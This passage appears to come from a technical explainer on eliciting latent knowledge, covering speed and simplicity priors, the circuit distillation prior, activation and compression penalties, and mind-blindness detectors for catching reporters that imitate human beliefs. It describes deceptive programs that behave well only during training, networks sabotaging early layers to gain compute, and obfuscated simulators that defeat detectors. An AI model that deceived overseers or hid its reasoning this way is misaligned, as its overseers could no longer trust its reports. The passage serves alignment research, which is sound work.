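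To fix this, Hubinger proposed testing the heads on every conceivable input instead. No one could list all those inputs, so he suggested training an adversary, as in a GAN, to search for inputs on which the check fails. To use real videos in its check, an imitating network would then have to recognise which inputs were real. Hubinger thought this might take nearly as many bits as the world-model, since identifying footage that could really occur requires a model of how the world works.

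He found a possible shortcut in digital signatures. Anyone can verify with a public key that the holder of the matching private key signed a document, but only the holder can sign new ones. If the training data contain a public key and some documents signed with it, an imitating network could treat a valid signature as proof that a document is real. An adversary that had seen the data could supply those signed documents, and a world-model that predicted them would have to capture a good deal of human language.

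The attack fails if the adversary has no access to the data, because it can't produce any signed documents. It also fails if the adversary is perfect and can sign any document, since a valid signature no longer distinguishes real documents from invented ones. A practical adversary would be imperfect and have some information about the data. Hubinger feared that having to keep the data from the adversary would make the method almost impossible to implement.

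### Event avoidance

Testing every conceivable input includes situations that no training video contains, such as a person who has lived for a million years. Describing how such a person would behave would take many bits. A human model in which people always choose to die sooner needs only the bits for that choice, and still fits all the training data. The heads can also agree more easily, because they never have to answer questions about people that old. The objective can therefore favor a false description of people that makes the world simpler.

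*a problem and three ideas* had anticipated the general problem that a network might make its heads agree by making the world so simple that every question has a simple answer. Christiano's remedy was a stop-gradient. When gradient descent reduces the disagreement between the heads, it treats the honest head's answers as fixed and adjusts only the imitating head's. Simplifying the world can then no longer reduce the disagreement by changing the honest answers. He felt uneasy about this remedy because it made the algorithm look more likely to work but made its overall effect harder to reason about, and he could not find an equivalent for a search over programs.

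Hubinger's procedure first draws a human model uniformly, with no preference for simplicity, and uses it to compute the honest answers. It then draws a human model from the simplicity prior for the imitating head, which has to match those answers. Changing this later model so that people avoid some event can't alter the honest answers, so it doesn't make the test easier to pass.

Hubinger calculated that this gives the intended network a factor-of-two advantage over event avoidance, which might not be enough if an event saves many bits. He suspected that repeating the construction could make the factor as large as necessary, but hadn't done the analysis. He also thought a neural network probably couldn't carry out the uniform draw, because choosing parameters uniformly doesn't choose functions uniformly. Many more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. He hoped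 that an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect, but had no strong argument that it would.

### Understandability checking

If a thief has fooled the camera, an honest head and an imitating head should give different answers. A prior that requires the heads to agree on every conceivable input would therefore rule out the honest network. To avoid this, Hubinger limited the check to questions that a person should be able to understand and answer correctly.

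Part of the network has to decide which questions those are. If it tested whether the human model gives the right answer, the heads would have to agree only where they already agreed, so every human model would pass and no bits would be saved. The test could instead consult a second, complete description of a competent person, but that description would take about as many bits as the original human model and would probably use up the entire saving.

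The test has to capture what a person should understand while adding few bits to the two heads. Hubinger had no satisfactory definition and admitted that assuming such a test would be short was "somewhat sketchy". He still thought this was more likely than the other problems to turn out not to be a problem, because it seemed to him that a short test ought to exist.

### Rocks for brains

Suppose the human model describes people who understand nothing. If the network uses this model to decide which questions people should understand, it will pick none. The heads then never have to agree, so the network passes the check on every input.

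Such a network would fail to predict the training labels, so training would not select it. It still removes almost all of the saving for the honest network, because the saving depends on how rarely random human models pass the check. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a person who understands nothing. At least one random human model in 2²⁰, or about a million, then passes, so passing can save at most 20 bits, while the honest head takes 10,000 bits to specify. In the earlier condition, h* is now the person who understands nothing, and K(h*) is far too small.

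Hubinger also described a version that does fit the training data. Its human model has enough detail to answer questions about people, but represents them as understanding no other subject. The heads only have to agree on questions about people, and the network saves the bits needed to describe people's beliefs about everything else.

A test that doesn't depend on the human model would block both versions. Hubinger noted that the test wouldn't have to cover everything people understand. It could pick out a reasonably large class of questions that people always answer correctly, such as questions about basic facts. This would require a short definition of "basic fact" that doesn't refer to people. Hubinger didn't think that would be very difficult, but he didn't give a definition.

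### What remained

Christiano had promised a simpler algorithm, clearer definitions and working code if the ideas proved important. Neither he nor Hubinger reported an implementation in these posts, and Hubinger thought people should wait to convert the priors into loss functions until one of the priors withstood all the known attacks. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote of his algorithm, "I don't think I succeeded". He was still reasonably optimistic that another approach could handle predictable errors in the labels and a network's ability to reuse its model of people. Later that year, the Alignment Research Center report used a similar construction in its proposal to penalise reporters that work with many predictors.

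To use the 2021 version of the two-headed objective, developers would have to choose which inputs to test the heads for agreement on. If they used only the training data, an imitating network could get the same discount by predicting those data. If they used every conceivable input, a human model that understands nothing would eliminate the discount. Hubinger considered each problem "essentially fatal" to the version it affects.

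## Penalties on computing time

The two-headed objective penalises description length. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising the time a reporter takes to answer, since a direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference and a human simulator has to do its own. The loss becomes

total loss = label error + λT

where T is the reporter's computing time on a question. In their sample code, the weight λ is 0.1 and a clock times the reporter. They note that real developers would calculate T from the network's architecture and the input, because gradient descent can work with such a calculation but not with a clock reading. The penalty also requires a network that can vary how long it runs.

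A training process that prefers faster models has a speed prior, an idea that dates from 2000. Speed can be measured in many ways. The measures in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) include the number of steps a program takes, either on average or in the worst case, and the size and depth of a circuit. A circuit's size is its number of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

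### When looking up beats inferring

As an invented example, suppose the human's net contains 40 yes-or-no events that the camera didn't show, such as whether a certain door opened. A simulator that checks every combination must consider 2⁴⁰ cases, or about 10¹². A translator that reads a million of the predictor's variables and performs ten operations on each uses 10⁷ operations. Even if the simulator uses just one operation per case, it performs about 100,000 times as many operations as the translator. If both reporters fit the labels, any positive λ selects the translator.

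Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator has to read one in every hundred. At ten operations per variable read, the translator needs 10¹² operations. Suppose also that the simulator tries only the 1,000 most common explanations instead of checking every combination. At a million operations per explanation, it needs 10⁹ operations. If one of those explanations gives the right answer in every training episode, the simulator fits the labels perfectly and uses a thousandth as many operations as the translator.

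Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure. If inference in the human's net is easy enough, the computing time it needs doesn't depend on the predictor, while the time needed for translation can keep rising as the predictor grows. They don't think exact inference is feasible in general, because the world contains problems whose difficulty increases exponentially. But the simulator only has to solve the problems that appear in training, and a problem too hard for the simulator may also be too hard for the predictor.

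Developers could respond by making the training questions harder. The next table, also invented, compares three reporters on two sets of questions, with λ at 10⁻¹⁴ per operation.

| Reporter | Operations per question | Errors on set A | Total loss on A | Errors on set B | Total loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10¹² | 0% | 0.010 | 0% | 0.010 |
| Simulator with a quick search | 10⁹ | 5% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.100 |
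| Simulator with a longer search | 10¹¹ | 0.5% | 0.006 | 2% | 0.021 |

Set A is hard enough to defeat the quick search, but the simulator can search for longer and still have a lower total loss than the translator. Only set B selects the translator. Christiano and colleagues therefore require training questions on which translation saves time more efficiently than any other change to the simulator. They can't rule out that a clever dataset would achieve this, and they find this counterexample much more hopeful than the one to a penalty on size, but they have no general method for writing such questions. If they had to train a reporter at short notice, they would ask highly skilled people to write questions that are as demanding as possible for a simulator but easy for anyone who knows what really happened.

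Christiano and colleagues would also settle for less than a fully honest reporter. The penalty might produce one that translates most of the time but also uses shortcuts that sometimes mislead it. That reporter would contain a direct translator. If developers knew the shortcuts, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. Developers usually wouldn't know the shortcuts, so Christiano and colleagues suggest imitative generalisation. People would look for notes that help them do well on the penalised task, and these notes would include both the translation and the shortcuts. The same people would then use the notes to give the best answers they could, without trying to save time. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that they could improve their penalties enough for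 a typical bad reporter to contain a translator in this way.

### Why speed alone is not enough

Hubinger was more sceptical of penalising computing time. The fastest way to answer a fixed set of questions is often to store the answers in a table. A strong enough penalty on time would therefore select a reporter that has memorised the training data and can't answer anything else. To prevent this, the prior also has to favour short descriptions. But the translator may take many more bits to describe than the simulator, possibly enough to outweigh the time it saves. Hubinger had found many terms that help the translator when added to a preference for simplicity, but none of them worked without that preference. None was therefore a full solution if translation can be arbitrarily complex.

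One reader objected that a lookup table isn't always the fastest option. Looking up one of n entries takes a circuit with depth proportional to log n, while checking whether a number is odd only requires reading its last binary digit, however many numbers there are. The reply was that realistic tasks need more depth than a lookup. This seems right for inference about a whole vault, but a translator that only had to read a few variables might be an exception.

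Hubinger thought the best way to balance speed and simplicity might be to penalise circuit size. A circuit can't reuse gates in a loop, so it needs new gates for each repetition. The number of gates therefore measures both how much the circuit computes and how long its description is. Developers don't have to add a separate penalty on description length and choose its weight, as they do when they count a program's steps. Hubinger had no argument that this balance would favour the translator, and no strong argument that it wouldn't.

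Ordinary networks may already have some preference for small circuits. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a set of slides, presents a mathematical result about Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible networks by their probability given the data. If a small circuit can compute a function, Bayesian learning needs relatively few examples to learn it, even with a very large network. The result depends on how the prior scales, has other important caveats, and doesn't directly cover gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible networks.

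### The circuit distillation prior

The circuit distillation prior, proposed in 2022, adds another term to the penalty on circuit size. Because a translator depends on how its predictor represents things, it contains much more information about the predictor than a simulator does, and the new prior rewards reporters for this information. For a reporter f and a predictor M,

p*(f) = p(f) × fit(f) × consistent(f) × Pr(M′ = M | f answers correctly using M′)

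Here p(f) is the circuit prior, which halves with every additional gate. The next two factors are 1 if the reporter fits the labels and passes a consistency check, and 0 otherwise. M′ is a predictor drawn at random from the circuit prior. The last factor is the probability that M′ is exactly M, given that f answers the training questions correctly when it reads M′.

Write c for the number of gates in a circuit. Up to a constant, and with some approximation, the penalty on a reporter is c(f) minus the size of the smallest predictor with which f still works. The proposers argue that the translator needs the whole of M, because it does almost none of the inference itself. The simulator needs only H, the part of M that models people. The translator D therefore has a smaller penalty than the simulator S if

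c(D) < c(S) + c(M) − c(H)

A plain circuit prior requires c(D) < c(S). Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulator has 200 billion gates, the predictor has 1,000 billion, and the predictor's model of people has 100 billion. The translator must then have fewer than 200 billion gates under the plain prior, but it can have up to 1,100 billion under the new one. A simulator with its own model of people does worse than one that uses the predictor's, because it needs extra gates and contains no information about M.

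A simulator could try to earn the same reward by storing a copy of some of M's gates and giving nonsense answers whenever the predictor lacks them. Each gate it checks adds one gate to the smallest predictor that works with it, but the check also adds at least one gate to the simulator, so the simulator gains nothing.

A more serious threat is a simulator that can recognise M from a few characteristic calculations without looking at every gate. The translator's extra allowance would then shrink from c(M) − c(H) to the number of gates in this test. The proposers think such a test would be hard to construct because it would need fewer gates than the part of M it identifies, without having a shorter description. If its description were shorter, "the smallest circuit that passes this test" would be a shorter description of that part of M, contradicting their assumption that training has already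 found the shortest predictor that fits the data. They could not rule out a test that meets both conditions.

The prior's proposers say that it improves on using circuit size alone but doesn't solve the problem. It still selects the simulator if the predictor is small and the translator is very large. The consistency check may add little, because a simulator can imitate people on the questions they can answer and invent a consistent world for the rest. The proposers also leave open how to apply the prior to a real network. They suggest starting with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another, to measure how much a reporter helps reconstruct its predictor.

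### How large a translator can grow

Whether these conditions hold depends on how large the translator is relative to the predictor. A reader of the Alignment Research Center report argued that if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, no method can be guaranteed to find it, so a solution has to show that such cases are impossible. One of the report's authors replied that translation can become arbitrarily complex as the predictor grows, but not necessarily more complex than the predictor. If translation always needed 0.1 per cent of the predictor's computation, for instance, training the two together might be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone.

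This hope is based on the view that a predictor counts as knowing a fact only if it uses the fact to reduce its loss. A reporter should then need no more computation than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would need a formal definition of knowledge.

Even if this is true, the plain penalty on time still fails. If a predictor needs 10¹⁵ operations, 0.1 per cent of that is 10¹², ten times what the longer search in the table needs. A limit relative to the predictor helps the circuit distillation prior much more, since the translator's allowance there also grows with the predictor. The proposers regard a translator smaller than its predictor as the easier case and spend most of their analysis on larger translators.

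### What speed costs in capability

A model that saves time by taking shortcuts may fail when conditions change. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns how spheres bounce inside a box. In training, spheres mostly collide with their neighbours. The simplest program has one rule for a collision between any two spheres, but the fastest checks only for collisions between neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. Training on more varied collisions would fix this, so the harm from a speed penalty depends partly on the training data.

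In the ELK proposal, the penalty applies only to the reporter, so the predictor can keep its accuracy as long as developers train the two separately. But the reporter may generalise badly. If it learns to skip checks that were unnecessary in training, it could miss the unfamiliar kinds of tampering it was meant to report.

Hubinger also considers evidence from double descent, in which a network's errors on new data first fall as the network grows, then rise to a peak around the size just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fall again. The smallest network that fits the data is therefore near this peak. A reader pointed out that these experiments vary a network's width, which hardly changes its speed if the computations within each layer run in parallel. Hubinger similarly suggested penalising depth instead of total size, since networks with very different ratios of width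 to depth can perform about equally well.

Another concern is that a strong speed prior would be a poor guide to quantum mechanics, whose laws fit on a page but take enormous amounts of computation to simulate. It may be a better guide to living things, which evolved to save energy. The human brain has a great deal of memory but is slow at long chains of calculation, and it still generalises well. Hubinger points out that nobody knows how much of this ability to generalise comes from the preference for speed.

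### Speed penalties and deceptive programs

Some researchers hope that penalising time would also help against deceptive programs, which behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) argues that such programs use extra computation to plan the deception and to check whether training is over. A penalty on the longest time a program ever takes might miss this, because the program could plan its deception on easy tasks, where it has time to spare. A penalty on average time counts the extra computation on every task.

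*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs that search for good actions.

| Program | How it chooses what to pursue in training | Description | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Uses a stored goal that fits the training task | Medium | Shortest |
| Fast deceptive | Checks whether it is in training and, if so, uses the stored goal | Longest | Slightly longer |
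| Simple deceptive | Starts from a very simple goal and works out each time that it should play along | Shortest | Longest |

The honest program is slightly shorter and slightly faster than the fast deceptive one. Whether it also scores better than the simple deceptive program depends on how heavily time is penalized relative to description length. If storing the training goal takes 1,000 bits and working it out takes a billion operations per task (invented figures), the honest program scores better when the penalty for a million operations is larger than the penalty for one bit.

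According to the post, storing a fact should usually take less computation than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. It cites chess programs, where a few years of better rules of thumb improve play as much as an exponential increase in computing power. This supports the general idea but doesn't show how much computation stored knowledge saves in neural networks. A commenter also doubted the comparison itself, which assumes that training can produce a general search procedure separate from any goal.

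Developers could implement the penalty by letting a network run repeatedly on its own output and allowing more runs only when it performs badly. They could also attach output branches to its earlier layers and reward it for answering from them. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* warns that an already deceptive network could sabotage its early layers to get more computing time.

Memory weakens the argument, since a program that can store its conclusions from one task to the next only has to plan its deception once. A program could also contain its own search for ways to solve a task. Hubinger argues that the quickest such search would take whichever solution is easiest to find rather than the fastest one, and that this solution is likely to be simple and might be deceptive. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that many of these arguments lack formal proofs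 and may not apply to neural networks. It proposes maze games as a small-scale way to study deceptive behaviour.

The argument about deception doesn't apply to the human simulator. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* counts computation as misbehaviour only if it doesn't improve performance in training. A human simulator has no hidden plan to maintain, and all its inference about what a person would conclude helps it match the labels. A speed penalty can remove that inference only if translation gives the same answers with less computation.

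## Penalties on what the reporter reads and on what it knows about people

A human simulator can be both short and fast, so a penalty on size or running time may not remove it. Researchers have proposed penalizing the reporter instead for things that only a simulator needs, either what it reads from the predictor, such as the finished footage, or what it knows about people, such as how they reason.

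### Variables that the predictor computes late

The predictor computes the forecast video last, since it needs no further computation after that. A translator can answer a question about the diamond from variables that the predictor computed earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations (the numbers a network computes for a particular input) to read. They then penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into producing those activations. They compare this to attaching a question-answering branch to every layer of a network and preferring the branches on earlier layers.

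A reporter could avoid this penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and recomputing everything itself, so its own computation has to be penalized too. The sample code combines the two penalties. The predictor draws its internal state at random from a probability distribution, and the reporter receives only the random numbers used in that draw, the early footage, and the actions. To use a variable, the reporter has to recompute it and everything it depends on. Late variables therefore take the longest, so an ordinary penalty on computing time covers both.

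Suppose a thief puts up a screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips on camera. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips before the video ends, because what people believe about the diamond depends on that.

In other episodes the order is reversed. A thief might first tamper with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and decide later whether to steal it. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, a reporter can predict what people will believe, even though the theft is still undecided. The following table uses invented figures and assumes that the predictor computes each episode in ten stages that require equal computation. In the second episode the thief decides not to steal the diamond, so the label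 "yes" is correct.

| Training episode | Translator | Simulator | Reporter that stops at whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen rips after the theft | 4 stages | 9 stages | 4 stages |
| The thief disables the camera, then gives up | 7 stages | 2 stages | 2 stages |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

All three reporters match the labels, and the mixed one has the smallest penalty. In use, it would say the diamond is safe even when the thief steals it.

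Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a reporter that is penalized for each variable it reads, so it reads them gradually from the beginning and searches for any argument that already settles the answer. If the penalty for the next variable is large enough, even a long search is worthwhile. If people label only the cases they are sure of, the reporter can stop even earlier and answer "yes" once it is very unlikely that anyone will be confident the diamond is gone. Training will favour this shortcut if it saves time anywhere in the training data. The vault's search for good plans could then make matters worse by choosing tampering precisely because the reporter fails to report it.

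This counterexample needs only the ordinary assumption that people's beliefs are sometimes easier for the predictor to foresee than the facts. But the mixed reporter still contains a translator, which it uses whenever the facts come first, so it is the kind of partly honest reporter from which the researchers hoped to extract a translator through imitative generalisation.

### Reading fewer activations

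Entrants to the 2022 prize contest proposed other ways to penalize access. One penalty was based on the number of activations the reporter uses. Another gave the same activations to a second model, a reconstructor, and penalized the reporter if the reconstructor could predict parts of the footage from them. A simulator needs the footage, so it should have difficulty using only activations that don't reveal the footage. Entrants also suggested an architecture in which the reporter has to do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor.

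If the reporter can choose what to read in each episode, these penalties also fail when a thief disables the camera. The reporter may need only one activation, which records that the camera is disabled, to predict what people will believe, but thousands to find out what happened to the diamond. A reconstructor may also recover less about the footage from that one activation than from the thousands. The Alignment Research Center noted that these counterexamples have the same structure as its earlier one but are not technically the same, so it was unclear whether the proposals deserved prizes. Most of the proposals included other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

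Developers could give the reporter a small, fixed set of activations for each question, so that it doesn't choose what to read. This would work in the Game of Life, where the cells around one place at one time show whether a glider is there. But a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, adding each claim as it infers it. A claim's position on the list would then depend on what the predictor had inferred before, or on essentially random details. No fixed set of positions would reliably contain the claims about the diamond, so even an honest reporter would have to search the list and choose what to read.

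The remaining option is to choose the activations at random, train a reporter on each random set, and hope that some sets allow translation but not imitation. But a translator may need many more activations than a simulator. Suppose, for illustration, that a translator needs a million particular activations and a simulator needs ten others. If developers drop each activation with a probability of one in a million, about 37 per cent of the sets keep everything the translator needs. Only about one in 100,000 of those sets lacks something the simulator needs. Developers would have to train roughly 270,000 reporters, on average, to get one that could translate but not imitate, and no other dropping rate gives noticeably better odds.

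Dropping activations in well-chosen groups might improve these odds. The contest's judges thought such patterns could be quantitatively stronger but would face the same counterexamples as other limits on reading. The effort could still be useful if it produced even one translator, because developers could distrust a plan whenever any reporter warned of tampering.

Some entrants wanted to hide parts of the input instead. If the data might contain a clue that reveals the theft to people, a simulator has to work out whether people saw it. However, a modified simulator can choose the best answer given its uncertainty about the clue. It can also assume that people were confident, since otherwise the question would not be in the training set. Reasoning about missing footage is harder than about complete footage, but the predictor also has to do it when it works from the same masked data.

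### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and a third entrant who used the name "P" proposed using another model to discard information before it reaches the reporter. This compressor turns the predictor's whole state into a shorter summary, Z. Z should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions about the vault, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Training can encourage this by penalizing the length of Z, or by penalizing the compressor when a reconstructor predicts the footage from Z. The reporter sees only Z, so predicting what people will believe should be hard, and answering honestly should be easier.

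The weakness is that the compressor can do the imitation itself. It can predict how probable people would find each combination of answers to the questions after watching the footage, then store one combination in a code that gives the most probable combinations the shortest strings. In the earlier example, where the footage left the owner 98.9 per cent sure that the diamond was safe, an ideal code needs about 0.02 bits for "safe" and 6.5 bits for "stolen". A reporter that decodes Z will then repeat the owner's mistakes without having to simulate the owner itself.

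This summary does very well on both versions of the penalty. It contains nothing about the footage beyond what follows from the answers, and it discards everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning for people. According to the Alignment Research Center, it is substantially better than any summary that would help a translator.

It is less clear whether a real compressor could compute this. The simplest method would list every possible world to find the probability of each set of answers, which is far too slow. Tricks give a fast approximation in some settings, but the judges called the existence of such a trick a further pessimistic assumption. This extra assumption set the proposal apart from those defeated by counterexamples ARC had already listed, and the proposal won a prize. The judges expected that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate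 people in others. Compression may therefore make imitation harder without preventing it, and a reporter that is honest about only some subjects could still miss the theft.

### Hiding people from the model

The other way to handicap a simulator is to withhold information about people from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already argued that research on AI systems without models of people would add significantly to work on safety, though it acknowledged that models of people seem difficult to avoid. In 2021, Christiano considered whether this approach could help with honesty. If developers gave a model little information about people, or hid details of the training process from it, the model might be unable to predict people's answers and might report the information it has instead.

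A model with no information about people would have no description of them for a simulator to reuse, which would rule out the easiest kind of simulator. But Christiano thought some information would inevitably leak. Objects that people make give clues to how they reason and which concepts they find natural. A simulator can use these clues, while a translator might not be able to, so training could produce something between the two. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless but would be uncomfortable relying on that.

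Hiding information does even less against a simulator that learns for itself how people interpret footage. Developers have to train the reporter on people's answers, and Christiano pointed out that those answers already contain enough information to infer the people's world-model. Hiding more of the outside world would not remove that information.

Christiano also disliked relying on a fixed set of secrets while the system trying to infer them became more capable. In cryptography, a good design stays secure even if an opponent knows everything about the method except a key. Christiano thought hiding facts about people was more like hiding the method. He had elsewhere hoped to make the training process too complex to imitate by adding more AI systems to it. He considered this closer to holding a key, because the developers' systems can grow along with the model. He left hiding facts about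 people as an option to revisit if other approaches failed.

Developers could also let the model learn about people but try to keep that information out of certain activations. A second network, the adversary, would try to extract facts about people from those activations, and training would reward the model when the adversary failed. The test is meaningful only if the adversary can't produce those facts without the activations. Developers can't rerun history with different people to check whether the adversary's guesses depend on the activations, so they would have to limit how much it can learn on its own. But the model can more easily encode facts in a form that a limited adversary can't extract.

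### A reporter that is blind to minds

McCarter entered a penalty of this kind in the 2022 contest and called its aim "mind-blindness". People who label the videos also write an explanation of each answer. An auxiliary model learns to predict these explanations from the predictor's state, and its activations should come to represent how people interpret what they see. A detector then tries to predict the auxiliary model's activations from the reporter's. The two losses are

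detector's loss = mean squared error + γ‖w‖²

reporter's loss = error on the labels − α × detector's loss

where w stands for the detector's weights, and α and γ set the strength of each term. The minus sign means that the reporter does better when the detector does worse.

If the reporter contains the same simulation as the auxiliary model, the detector only has to copy or reorder the relevant activations. If it contains no simulation, the detector's loss is higher, because the detector must either make large errors or build a simulation itself, which increases the penalty on its weights. McCarter argued that any positive α would therefore remove the simulation, provided the reporter could answer equally well without it. He did not otherwise settle how to choose α. He also expected it to be hard to collect data that would make the auxiliary model learn how people reason about a video, and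 not only what the video shows.

This penalty might also fall on a direct translator. People answer the training questions correctly, so an activation that records whether the diamond is there can also be used to predict their answers. The Alignment Research Center observed that any such penalty needs a definition of predicting people that differs from reporting well. One possibility is to test predictions on questions where people are unsure, which the reporter's training set leaves out. Another is to test predictions of something other than people's answers, such as how uncertain they think they are.

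Other entrants proposed other ways to compare the reporter with a model of people, either by measuring how much the reporter would have to change before it predicted human behaviour well or by looking for structural similarities between the two networks. The judges answered all these proposals with the same counterexample, an obfuscated human simulator.

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can use its inner workings. Cryptographers widely consider a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, plausible. If it is possible, nobody could adapt the rewritten reporter to another task except by asking it questions and reading its answers. Simpler disguises would defeat the proposals in the contest. Once the reporter was disguised, training a detector to learn about people from scratch would be as easy as training it to recover the reporter's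 knowledge of them, so the detector's failure would not indicate which reporter the developers had.

Obfuscation makes the simulator longer and slower, but it may have plenty of room for this. In the invented comparison of computing times, the quick simulator was 1,000 times faster than the translator, so a disguise that made it 100 times slower would still leave it ten times faster. In general, the disguised simulator wins whenever

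cost of simulation + cost of disguise < cost of translation

McCarter had anticipated a counterexample of roughly this form, in which learning a simulator and disguising it is easier than reporting accurately without one. He expected ordinary regularisation to favour the accurate reporter. That is reasonable if a translator is about as easy to learn as a simulator. But the contest focused on cases where a translator is much harder to learn, and there the same regularisation favours the disguised simulator.

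The judges gave this group of proposals honorable mentions, not prizes. The counterexample assumes nothing about the vault or the predictor beyond the usual assumption that simulation takes much less computation than translation. It leaves open how readily gradient descent would find a disguise in a real network. The penalty pushes gradient descent toward one, since any small change that makes the detector less accurate lowers the reporter's loss, whether the change removes the simulation or only scrambles it.

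### Reporters that work with only one predictor

A simulator works with many more predictors than a translator does. A translator might look for a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which gives meaningless answers if another predictor uses those variables differently. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, on top of a penalty on size or time.

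The logarithm measures how much the reporter reveals about its predictor. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and only eight predictors give sensible answers when combined with a certain reporter. Anyone who has the reporter needs three more bits to specify which of the eight is the right one, so the reporter saves 997 bits. The hope is that a translator saves enough bits this way that describing it and the predictor together takes fewer bits than describing the predictor and a simulator together.

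Nobody can count predictors one by one, so the sample code measures how easy it is to find a simpler one that still works. For a reporter and a candidate predictor with parameters θ, let

L(θ) = inconsistency with the reporter + ‖θ‖²

The inconsistency is high when people find the reporter's answers implausible given the candidate's forecasts. Gradient descent starts from the real predictor's parameters, θ₁, and looks for parameters θ₂ with a lower L. The reporter's penalty is then

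L(θ₁) − L(θ₂) + ‖θ_reporter‖²

With a simulator, the search can discard almost everything except the ability to produce plausible footage, so L(θ₂) is low and the penalty is high. With a translator, the search has to keep every variable the translator reads. Running a new search at each training step would be slow, but developers could keep one alternative predictor and update it alongside the real one.

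The search also needs a demanding test of plausibility. Otherwise, it could settle on a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, which would be compatible with almost any reporter. Christiano and colleagues suggest checking conditional probabilities as well, such as how likely a block is to stay where it was a moment ago. This predictor would fail the test because it assigns far too low a probability to almost every event.

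A simulator can defeat the penalty with the trick already described for the circuit distillation prior, by memorising its predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. The simulator then works with exactly one predictor, and no reporter can do better on that measure. The check takes hardly any time, because one random spot check before each question is enough to make some answers wrong with any other predictor.

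Memorising takes parameters, so the outcome depends on the length of the predictor's description. As before, h is the number of bits in the simulator's account of people and τ is the number in the translation. Let N be the number in the predictor. The simulator and predictor together take about h + N bits, whether or not the simulator stores a copy, because each memorised bit adds as much to the total as it saves. The translator can't save more bits than it contains, or more than the predictor contains, so the translator and predictor together take at least as many bits as the larger of τ and N. The next table gives two invented cases, in millions of bits.

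| Predictor, N | Account of people, h | Translation, τ | Translator and predictor, at best | Simulator and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 102 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The translator can win only if τ < h + N. The circuit distillation prior led to a similar condition on gate counts. The calculation also explains Christiano and colleagues' remark that the penalties on size and on working with many predictors must have equal weight. If savings counted for more than size, memorising would lower the total penalty.

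Their counterexample is the second case, a predictor with a short description and an enormous number of variables. A model of physics could be like this, because every atom follows the same few laws. Translation might still be long and slow, so penalties on size and computing time would fail here too. They object to their own example on the grounds that a good predictor must also describe the starting conditions, including the people in the room and everything it knows about their psychology. That would make N large, but both reporters shorten the description of people by about the same amount. The predictor might also store some simpler starting point from which people evolve. They doubt that the objection makes the penalty work but do not consider the question completely settled.

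Two contest entries tried to catch the memorising reporter by also penalising any reporter that would become compatible with many predictors after a small change, such as deleting the spot check. The Alignment Research Center replied that the check could be obfuscated together with the rest of the reporter. Removing it would then be as hard as learning to simulate people from scratch, and the whole reporter could still be simpler than a translator.

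The case of the simple predictor also suggested a different repair, shortening the translation. If a predictor represents the world in quarks, its reporter could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, rather than which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A search during training would then find a function of the predictor's variables that fits. A few facts might be enough to single out diamonds, while a simulator has to contain everything people believe about them. Christiano and colleagues thought that this, combined with the penalty on working with many predictors, could plausibly make the translator and its predictor shorter than the simulator and its predictor. The search could still return a simulator, though, because a simulator's answers about diamonds fit the same facts. To prevent this, the reporter would have to include a short description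 of the allowed functions that excludes simulators. Christiano and colleagues proposed searching for such a description during training, but didn't know whether one exists.

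## Rewards for informative, consistent or continuous answers

Obfuscation can hide how a reporter computes its answers, but not the answers themselves. Some objectives therefore judge only the answers, rewarding a property that honest answers should have and imitated ones should lack. People can't check each answer individually when they have no way to learn the truth, so these objectives compare answers with one another or measure what someone can do with them.

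### Answers that vary with the world

If two vaults look the same on camera but a thief has emptied one, a human simulator gives the same answers about both, while a direct translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center mentions measuring this variation by how hard the answers are to predict or by how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

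A simulator can vary its answers at random. It works out which histories a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, and how probable each one is. It then draws one of these histories and describes it, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the outcome of the draw. The predictor's internal state differs between the two vaults, so the simulator can give different answers for them, but the difference is unrelated to the theft.

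Random answers can even earn a larger reward than honest ones. Suppose a guard leaves by the left-hand door on 90 per cent of nights, out of the camera's view, and people think either door equally likely (the figures are invented). Honest answers about the door carry 0.47 bits of information on average, and random draws from people's beliefs carry 1 bit. The draws barely affect the label error, because people label only cases they are sure of, where nearly every history they consider possible gives the same answer. If imitation is much simpler and faster than translation, imitation with a random seed is too. The contest's judges gave honorable mentions to the best proposals of this kind.

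### Answers that help a second model

A randomly chosen story is hard to predict, but it is of little use to anyone. Many entrants therefore trained a second model to do some task with the help of the reporter's answers, and rewarded the reporter when the answers helped:

total loss = label error − λU

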